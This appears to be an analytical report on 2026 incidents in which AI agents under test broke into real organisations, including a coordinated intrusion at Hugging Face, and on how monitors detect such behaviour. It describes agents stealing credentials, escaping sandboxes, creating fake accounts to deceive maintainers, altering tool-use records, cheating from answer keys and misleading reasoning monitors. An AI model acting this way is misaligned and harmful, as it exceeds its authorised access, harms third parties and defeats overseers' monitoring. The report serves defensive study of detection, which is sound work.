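Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery of the intrusion to a system in which a language model sorts through security records. The system detected the intrusion by linking several signals, none of which revealed it alone. Hugging Face did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's.

Accounts of how well Hugging Face's detection worked differ slightly, although they all draw on *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline Hugging Face published on 27 July. noze says that several security tools produced signals but nothing connected them during the attack. Hatagale says the system did connect them but did not rate the result as urgent enough to page the on-call team. Hatagale's version fits better with the July disclosure. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and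 the disclosure lists among its fixes that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents had access to Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, until the company cut them off on 13 July. This was fast compared with the median intrusion detection time of 10 days cited by Air and colleagues, but far too slow to stop the agents from gaining control of several clusters, which took them 13 hours.

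Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in unusual detail, partly because it recovered logs from the machine the agents had used as a base. It matched these with its own logs and identified about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The real total was probably higher, because this count covers only what the company could recover.

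| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over workers and clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and code storage |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

These daily counts come from noze and add up to the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. On the busiest day the agents averaged more than five recorded actions a minute. Most of the actions failed. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces passages in which the company says the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed attempts, and that its staff had to connect weak signals across several systems while new attempts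 kept arriving.

The agents' many failures helped them stay hidden, but could also help a defender, because a careful human intruder avoids making thousands of mistakes when each refused request leaves a record. According to Elastic, Hugging Face's responders also noticed that the agents repeated steps that had already worked, followed skilled moves with badly formed commands, and searched for terms connected with the benchmark. Elastic suggests using these signs to interpret other alerts rather than as alerts themselves. This seems right, since coding agents doing legitimate work also repeat themselves and make errors.

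People could not have read all these records in time, so Hugging Face used language models and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because it involved real attack code, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. Many of the agents' files were also encrypted. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that Hugging Face identified after decoding.

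### How many agents took part?

OpenAI's records show that many agents took part in the attack. To Hugging Face, it looked like the work of one intruder, and the company referred to "the agent" in its timeline. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

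OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small share ever used the board. Of 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, over 90% took part in the attack. One agent, which had inherited the work of the board's founder, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also developed words for claiming a piece of work, pausing it or objecting to it.

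No single agent had to do much. One found the credentials, another worked out how to run code, and others used what those two had posted. A monitor that scores each agent separately could therefore register a series of modest violations instead of one large attack. Most of the agents' communication passed through the shared server, so that was the natural place to observe the whole attack.

Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply because many agents' runs ended at about the start of 12 July, which was unrelated to defence. These included the runs of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why the runs ended. A drop in suspicious activity is therefore poor evidence that a defender has contained an intrusion, particularly when someone else controls how long the agents run.

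OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, but its scope was narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the message board in May or the later break-in at OpenAI. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's own investigation. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

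The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also had to estimate when individual actions happened. Their round figures establish that hundreds of agents took part, but a difference of 50 agents would mean little.

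The investigators found that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made the record of a tool's use differ from what happened. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, and the preparations were visible. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs are different from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, a defender should keep process and network records outside the agent's reach and compare them with the transcript.

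### The second break-in at OpenAI

While some agents attacked Hugging Face, others kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, they broke into Artifactory again through a new flaw, stole the key it uses to sign credentials, and used it to create a valid administrator credential. OpenAI reports no alert that day. The agents left the stolen key in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read.

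Agents running on a different internal model found the file there on 19 July. They used it to create a new administrator credential, so they regained control without any account or program from the first break-in. ATT&CK's persistence techniques mostly concern accounts and programs that an intruder leaves behind, but these agents used a file that other agents had stored.

An alert at 12:03 UTC that day reported unusual identity-related requests from accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, and most of the serious recorded damage happened in between:

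- At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.
- At 15:59, they gained root on the machine underneath a container through a publicly known flaw in Linux.
- At 16:35, they created a privileged container on OpenAI's cluster, and soon afterwards another one gave them access to a copy of a machine's disk.
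- At 16:48, they created another Artifactory administrator account.

OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the monitoring tool's credentials. If they had, they might have been able to interfere with the system that had just raised the alarm. Monitored machines should therefore not be able to access the monitor's credentials.

OpenAI's event table records that containers and storage created by agents were deleted at 17:11, but not who deleted them. If the agents deleted them, responders who arrived half an hour later would have found less on the machines than the logs recorded.

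In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers (called pods) that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The event table lists the creation of only three accounts, two of them on the server that OpenAI had taken offline earlier in the month. New administrator accounts are rare on most servers, so it would have taken little effort to send an alert for each one to a person who could check it against a list of approved changes.

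OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. It had better records of who was responsible, but needed Hugging Face's evidence to understand them. After reading the disclosure of 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

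### Actions and alerts side by side

The table lists the agents' main actions and what defenders noticed. The tactics are inferred from OpenAI's descriptions and use the names in version 20 of ATT&CK. "None reported" means neither company has described an alert, though there may have been one.

| Date (2026) | Action | ATT&CK tactic | Alert or missed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start leaving notes on a shared server | Command and Control, loosely | None reported; the agents used a valid credential |
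| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that server | Command and Control | An internal team noticed; no response described |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights and create two accounts | Privilege Escalation; Persistence | None reported until 5 July |
| 26–29 June | Agents install plug-ins and run commands through them | Persistence; Execution | None reported until 5 July |
| 27 June | An agent sweeps the network for open ports | Discovery | **Alert.** Responders investigated; the run continued |
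| 4 July | Agents overload the server | Impact | **Alert on 5 July.** Responders found the accounts and plug-ins; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new board | Command and Control | None reported, despite a flood of new folders |
| 9 July | Agents gain root beneath their sandbox and on an outside application | Privilege Escalation; Initial Access | OpenAI's network refused one connection; no alert reported |
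| 10 July | An agent shares 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | Credential Access | None reported |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face workers, gain root and set up remote control | Execution; Privilege Escalation; Command and Control | Hugging Face's tools produced signals, but with too low a priority |
| 12–13 July | Agents spread through clusters and the VPN, and copy code | Lateral Movement; Exfiltration | Hugging Face linked the signals and cut off access on 13 July |
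| 13 July | Agents take over OpenAI's Artifactory server again | Privilege Escalation; Credential Access | None reported |
| 19 July | Agents gain root and cluster control at OpenAI, and read 956 secrets | Privilege Escalation; Credential Access; Lateral Movement | **Alert at 12:03 UTC.** Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The agents' message board fits ATT&CK badly. The Command and Control tactic covers an intruder's communication with machines it has taken over, but these agents were helping one another, at first through a server they had permission to use. No ATT&CK tactic describes unauthorised cooperation between agents that should be working separately. Most of the other actions fit well, including everything that happened on Hugging Face's machines.

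Elastic has matched the stages of the attack to detection rules that its customers can already turn on. The rules focus on four outcomes: a data-processing program starts a command line or a download, a program collects credentials, someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, or a new or AI-related program contacts an unusual address. For example, agents created privileged containers at Hugging Face and read many Kubernetes secrets in a short time, and Elastic has a rule that detects each of these actions.

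This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Elastic worked from public reports and demonstrated its analysis on invented data. It has shown that suitable rules exist, but not that they would have fired in time or how many false positives they would have produced. Elastic also says its coverage is incomplete. The comparison does little to address the problem both companies had, since Hugging Face's tools did produce signals and OpenAI's alerts did reach people.

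All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, and so did the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents work at full speed through weekends, so an organisation that leaves them running needs someone on duty who has the authority to stop them.

### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the spring, OpenAI was already using such monitoring, but focused it on internal coding agents rather than on research tests like ExploitGym. The company has since extended the monitoring to training and testing.

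The claim is plausible. The extracts that Wijk and colleagues published confirm that the agents wrote openly about cheating, stolen credentials and attacks. The agents regained internet access a little over three days before the first Hugging Face worker exposed its settings, and they gained root access beneath their sandboxes on 9 July. A monitor that noticed either event within a day would have caught it in time.

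There is little evidence for this claim, though. OpenAI doesn't say which action would have triggered the page, how many of the agents' runs it tested the monitor on, or how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged. The number of false alarms matters a great deal in a hacking test, because nearly every honest agent writes about breaking into something. OpenAI also made the claim after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim because safeguards were outside their scope.

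OpenAI published a related result for another safeguard, auto-review, in which a second model examines risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. This makes it more plausible that a model could recognise this behaviour, but auto-review is a different system, and the result doesn't show when anyone would first have been paged.

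A page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The port-sweep alert gave OpenAI about 14 days' warning, far more than the one day it now promises. The responders who received the alert correctly identified the message board and the route into the network, but they let the run continue. On 19 July, when OpenAI did decide to stop the tests, it took more than five hours from alert to action. At that pace, a day's notice would have been enough to protect Hugging Face if the people on call had treated the alert as a reason to stop. OpenAI now expects them to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. That rule would probably have made more difference on 27 June than a better monitor.

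## What have agents done in other incidents and tests?

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026. Within three weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had each reported that agents under test had acted against real organisations or people. A security company also reported that a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot had cheated on a test by going online. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not have to break out to reach the internet, because somebody had left a connection open or deliberately provided one.

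### The UK AI Security Institute's open-internet test

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. In July it compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking.

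According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-hosting service, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

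The most serious sequence lasted more than a day. An agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It then proposed a change that contained malicious code. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report on what followed. The agent created a second GitHub account to endorse the change as if it were another person, and emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. It also hid instructions in a bug report for other people's coding agents to find. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used the second account to support the denial. A maintainer rejected the change.

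Little of this looked unusual in the records on AISI's own machines. The agent needed no extra privileges and, as far as AISI reports, set up no scheduled job. GitHub held the records of the new accounts. The alert on the morning of 28 July concerned data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then read the agent's activity, found the malicious proposal and ended every run within an hour of the alert, much faster than OpenAI had stopped its own tests on 19 July. But the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days before the alert. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

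The set-up contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its intended scope. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. However, some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had also granted internet access for downloading tools, which is hard to read as permission to deceive strangers under false names.

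AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though harm was sometimes narrowly avoided. The member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. If they had run it on an ordinary laptop, the agent might have reached their files.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. A later assessment (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

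All four incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because the test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, were misconfigured. The prompt did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognised at some point in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

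Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. It first needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. To pay for the number, it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, and it eventually found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

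An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by using credentials from an exposed web page. It stopped when it concluded that the system was unrelated to the exercise. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has published less about this incident.

Anthropic did not find any of these cases through an alert, although the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The two organisations it managed to contact in July had not noticed the break-ins either. Yet the fault should have been easy to detect with a network monitor. The machines were supposed to have no internet access, so any successful outside connection would have exposed the fault, without anyone having to judge what the agent was doing.

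Anthropic has changed its mind about how much the faulty set-up explains the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, largely because Claude's written reasoning described the targets as simulated. It has since said that it should not have relied so heavily on that reasoning. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it saw. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged possible harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the same kind of test, the research model carried on in most of the reruns, which suggests that it had originally stopped partly by luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

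This matters for monitoring because some of Anthropic's monitors also read the model's reasoning. When the company ran its newer after-the-fact monitors on the transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic was testing its own products on incidents it already knew about, but the failure shows that an agent's beliefs can mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning, even though they don't change the record of an action such as an upload to PyPI.

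Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that agents could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so they may do so less often on the real internet.

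### Meta, Google and the same test company

Meta's disclosure, on 5 August, is much less detailed. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), a spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), the evaluation tested hacking ability. Meta said the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. The Information, as cited by The News, reported that the model also altered the other company's internal systems.

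In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing and real-time anomaly detection. Irregular answered that this was the fault Anthropic had already disclosed and that no sandbox escape had occurred. The senator's concerns and Irregular's answer can both be valid, since an agent doesn't need to escape a sandbox that has an open connection, and a monitor could still have noticed the traffic. In its statement, Meta did not identify the log entry or alert that revealed the attack. Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts, according to Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

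Irregular's tests also led to incidents involving OpenAI and Google models, which Willison has collected. An OpenAI model attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name, much as Opus 4.7 had. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion when it found that the company was real. Google had known about the incidents since July but confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

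These incidents all involved one company's test environments, so they shouldn't be counted as independent containment failures at four developers. They are better evidence about the models, because separately trained systems from four developers all attacked real organisations when they had a hacking task and a working connection.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key

The account of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model comes from Frontier Security, a US company that was testing the model on defensive security tasks. Moonshot has made no disclosure of its own, and *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026), an article in China's National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), reports that the company declined to comment. The article also reports that the sandbox's network settings blocked most websites, but the model could still reach GitHub because it was on a short list of sites allowed for maintaining software packages.

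Kimi K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark's official repository from GitHub and read the answers from the files. The model used a connection that the settings allowed and, as The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes, hacked nobody, though some headlines called this a breakout. It did, however, go against the purpose of the test. A log would show a series of refused connections, then a successful one to GitHub and a set of new files. A coding agent fetching a software library could leave much the same record, so a defender would need to check which repository the agent downloaded.

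Frontier Security and AISI disagree about who was at fault. Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and said it had not intentionally allowed internet access. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. Frontier also took the episode as a sign that Kimi K3 lacks the internal restraint of other models. One shortcut is weak evidence of that, especially since AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

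### ROME's outbound connection

The ROME incident is older and did not involve a hacking test. *Let It Flow* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, a coding agent, by reinforcement learning. The agent attempted tasks in many sandboxes, and training strengthened the behaviour that scored well.

A cloud firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that broke security policy. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but then checked its training records and found that the alerts matched times when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a tunnel (a connection through which an outside machine can reach in) from a cloud server to an external address. It had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency,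 and its tasks had called for neither action.

The team was able to link the firewall alerts to the agent because it had kept timestamped records of each tool the agent used. The firewall log alone could not have shown that the agent was responsible, because a human intruder on the same servers would have caused the same alerts.

### Which actions recur?

The table compares the cases with the Hugging Face intrusion. It omits the January incident at Anthropic and OpenAI's incident with Irregular, for which few details are public. "None reported" means only that the published accounts do not mention such an action.

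| Case | Credentials and accounts | Privileges | Persistence | Egress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Stole credentials; created administrator accounts | Root and cluster administrator rights | Accounts and plug-ins | Internet access through a package server; stolen data |
| AISI test | Created GitHub accounts under false identities | None reported | Accounts and instructions that later agents reused | Tor traffic, emails and file transfers |
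| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took application and infrastructure credentials | Access to a live database | None reported | Bulk download of user data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Created email and PyPI accounts; used stolen credentials | Access to a security company's database | None reported | Upload of a malicious package |
| Anthropic research model | Read credentials from an exposed page | Access to a company's application | None reported | Scan of about 9,000 targets |
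| Meta model | None reported | Exploited a flaw in an outside service | None reported | Connection left open by mistake |
| Google Gemini | Guessed passwords; used exposed credentials | Access to protected systems | None reported | Connections to three companies |
| Kimi K3 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Download from GitHub |
| ROME | None reported | None reported | Possibly the tunnel | Tunnel to an outside address; mining traffic |

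Every case involves network egress, partly because of how the cases were selected. Developers searched for runs that had reached the internet, and an agent that misbehaved inside a sealed sandbox would rarely make the news. The use of credentials is a more interesting pattern because the agents had other ways in. They mostly used passwords and keys that had been left exposed, which requires little skill. Three of the cases also involved new accounts, two of them with accounts on outside services that would not appear in the operator's own logs.

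The Hugging Face case is the only one of these in which an agent gained root on a machine, though much of the security advice concentrates on this. Persistence is also rare. An agent with one task and about a day to finish it has little use for a job that survives a restart. Outside the Hugging Face case, AISI's agents came closest by creating GitHub accounts that outlasted the run.

Two agents sought money or computing power, as theories of power-seeking predict. Mythos 5 sought enough money to pay for a phone number. ROME's mining is harder to explain by its task, so it is the closest match to these theories among these cases.

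Other predicted behaviors do not appear in these incidents. None of the agents copied its own weights, and Anthropic specifically rules this out for its first three incidents. No published account describes an agent resisting shutdown, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task but could not. No account describes an agent switching off its operator's logs either, although AISI's agent edited its earlier GitHub activity to make it look harmless.

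The absence of these actions is only mildly reassuring because most of the agents had little opportunity to take them. Anthropic's tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems, so the agents probably couldn't reach the weights. In most cases, nobody knew anything was wrong during the run, so nobody tried to stop the agent.

### How well do these cases represent ordinary use?

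Most of the agents were instructed to break into something, and their developers' usual safeguards were off. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. A company deploying a coding agent with such safeguards has little reason to expect the agent to publish malware.

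The published numbers can't be used to estimate how often bad runs occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI's agents all had internet access, but Anthropic counted every run that could have had it, and many of those may have had no working connection. The difference is probably due more to the set-ups than to the models, since Mythos 5 appears in both sets of results.

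Some evidence comes from outside hacking tests. ROME, for example, was learning to write code. Willison reports that OpenAI agents, apparently working on a web research task, spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, sent hundreds of thousands of data queries and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a public note-taking tool. These agents were still in training or under test, but web research is much closer to what customers ask for than a capture-the-flag exercise.

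Several of the attacks followed circumstances that are also common at work. Opus 4.7 and the research model looked elsewhere when they could not reach their assigned targets, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Office software often fails, and people often give coding agents jobs that cannot be done with the access provided. These agents may already have an internet connection and a folder of their user's credentials. If an agent uses a colleague's key to finish a deployment, a filter built to detect cyberattacks will probably not stop it.

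## How can a monitor tell a warning sign from ordinary work?

An agent that logs in with a colleague's key leaves much the same record whether it is finishing a deployment or collecting access it should not have. Nearly all such logins will be harmless because agents rarely do anything seriously wrong, so if even an accurate monitor judges each action by itself, most of its alerts will be false positives. Knowing the agent's task and its other actions usually helps more than making the monitor more sensitive.

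### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which are harmful. A monitor flags 95% of the harmful tasks and 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a monitor this accurate would be good. It catches nine or ten of the harmful tasks and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

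The base rate is how common something is overall, here ten in a million. People who hear that a monitor is "95% accurate" tend to ignore the base rate and assume that most alerts are correct. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) examined this error in computer security and argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

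The share of alerts that are correct follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(harmful | alert) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of harmful tasks that the monitor flags, and *f* is the share of harmless tasks it flags. In the example, raising *d* from 95% to 100% would add half a correct alert on average and leave the 10,000 false alerts unchanged. For half of all alerts to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000. Axelsson warns in the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the false alarm rate a system needs may in some cases be too low to achieve.

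A much larger share of the same monitor's alerts would be correct where harm is common. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, agents took unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs. A monitor that caught 95% of those runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have raised nine or ten correct alerts and about one false one. The 1% rate is optimistic for a hacking test. A rule that worked well in a developer's hacking tests may therefore be nearly useless on an office network, where harm is rare, even if it flags the same actions.

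### Why a second signal helps less than it should

One remedy is to require two signals before raising an alert. If the second signal is as accurate as the first and independent of it, requiring both removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the correct ones. About 8% of the remaining alerts are then correct, and requiring a third such signal would raise that share to about 90%.

| Signals required for an alert | Harmful tasks flagged (of 10) | Harmless tasks flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
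|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, independent | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Three, independent | 8.6 | 1 | 90% |
| Two, when half of the harmless tasks that trigger one also trigger the other | 9.0 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The last row is probably closer to what happens on a real machine. Two signals are independent here if harmless tasks that trigger the first are no more likely than other harmless tasks to trigger the second. But one harmless event often triggers several rules. When an agent installs a database, the log may show a process running as root, a new service and a connection to an outside address. These look like separate pieces of evidence, but the installation caused all three.

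Two monitors may also miss the same things. Suppose each catches 95% of harmful tasks, and a company investigates every alert from either one. If the monitors' misses are independent, the company should miss only one harmful task in 400. But if both monitors read the same process log, neither will catch an action the log does not record.

A defender can measure the overlap by taking a thousand harmless tasks that triggered the first rule and counting how many also triggered the second. At the rates above, about ten would trigger both if the rules were independent. If the count is 500, the second rule adds very little.

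Signals from different places are more likely to be independent, though the database example shows that a process log and a network log can still record the same event. Hugging Face's system detected its intruders by linking weak signals, so combining them can work. How much it helps depends on finding signals that occur together in attacks but rarely do in ordinary work.

### What monitors flag in practice

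Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and has four known incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts, which gives a sense of the real base rate. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed.

The rate for agents at work in ordinary companies could be quite different. Anthropic deliberately searched a broad range of material, including training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking, and its count leaves out milder misconduct. Finding four incidents that Anthropic already knew about is also a fairly easy test for a search. But the two-stage design is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem. The first scan only had to discard 98% of the material without losing the cases that mattered,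 leaving a slower and more careful reviewer to identify misconduct in the rest.

OpenAI uses more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response:

- activation probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal numbers as it works
- a model that reviews the agent's activity
- an agent that investigates
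- a further automated investigation

Each layer can reduce the number of cases the next one has to check, but it can also discard a harmful one. If each of four layers kept 95% of the harmful cases and the layers' errors were independent, about 81% of those cases would reach a person.

IT Brief UK reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. The average was about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is mildly encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison cannot show how many cases both they and the monitor missed.

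In a Google DeepMind publication, Shah and Flynn report that a prototype monitor reviewed a million coding-agent tasks after they had finished. The monitor classified each flagged event by type of threat and sent its findings to people for review. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misinterpreted something or were overeager to achieve the user's goal, rather than from agents working against the user.

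The announcement doesn't give the number of events the monitor flagged or the number that did damage, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate from it. Google DeepMind says it tracks the share of activity monitored, the share of misaligned behaviour caught, and the time taken to respond. None of these would show whether reviewers were spending most of their time on harmless events.

An event caused by overeagerness isn't necessarily a false positive, though. An overeager agent can still do damage, for example by deleting the wrong folder. Shah and Flynn include unintentional data deletion among the problems their live monitor for the Gemini Spark agent can respond to. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring lists mistakes among the things a monitor may need to detect.

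The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Suppose that, besides the ten seriously harmful tasks, about a thousand in a million involve a damaging mistake. If the monitor catches these equally well, about 9% of its alerts are correct, compared with 0.1% when only the ten count. A company looking only for a scheming agent will therefore see almost nothing but false alarms, but it will find the alerts worth reading if it also wants to catch deleted files and misused credentials.

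### How often do coding agents trigger security rules?

Very little public data exists on this. The best available figures come from Sophos's week of data on customers' Windows machines. Some Sophos rules block an action, while others only record it. The figures below are shares of the alerts that coding agents triggered, measured by the number of machines affected.

| Type of rule | Largest categories |
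|---|---|
| Blocks the action | Credential access, 56.2%; execution (running commands or programs), 28.8% |
| Records the action only | Evasion of defences, 38.5%; command and control, 34.0%; execution, 11.1% |

The figures in the table are not false positive rates. Sophos does not say how many machines ran agents without triggering an alert, so the table does not show whether alerts were common or rare. Sophos also did not establish that every case was harmless. It called one "almost certainly benign" but could not confirm the purpose of another, in which an agent tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder.

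In these figures, alerts from agents are concentrated in a few rules. One rule, which detects programs that decrypt data saved by a web browser, accounted for 42.6% of the blocks in the credential category. A popular add-on that lets agents operate a browser triggers this rule in normal use, so a single product can generate many alerts that look like separate suspicious events on separate machines.

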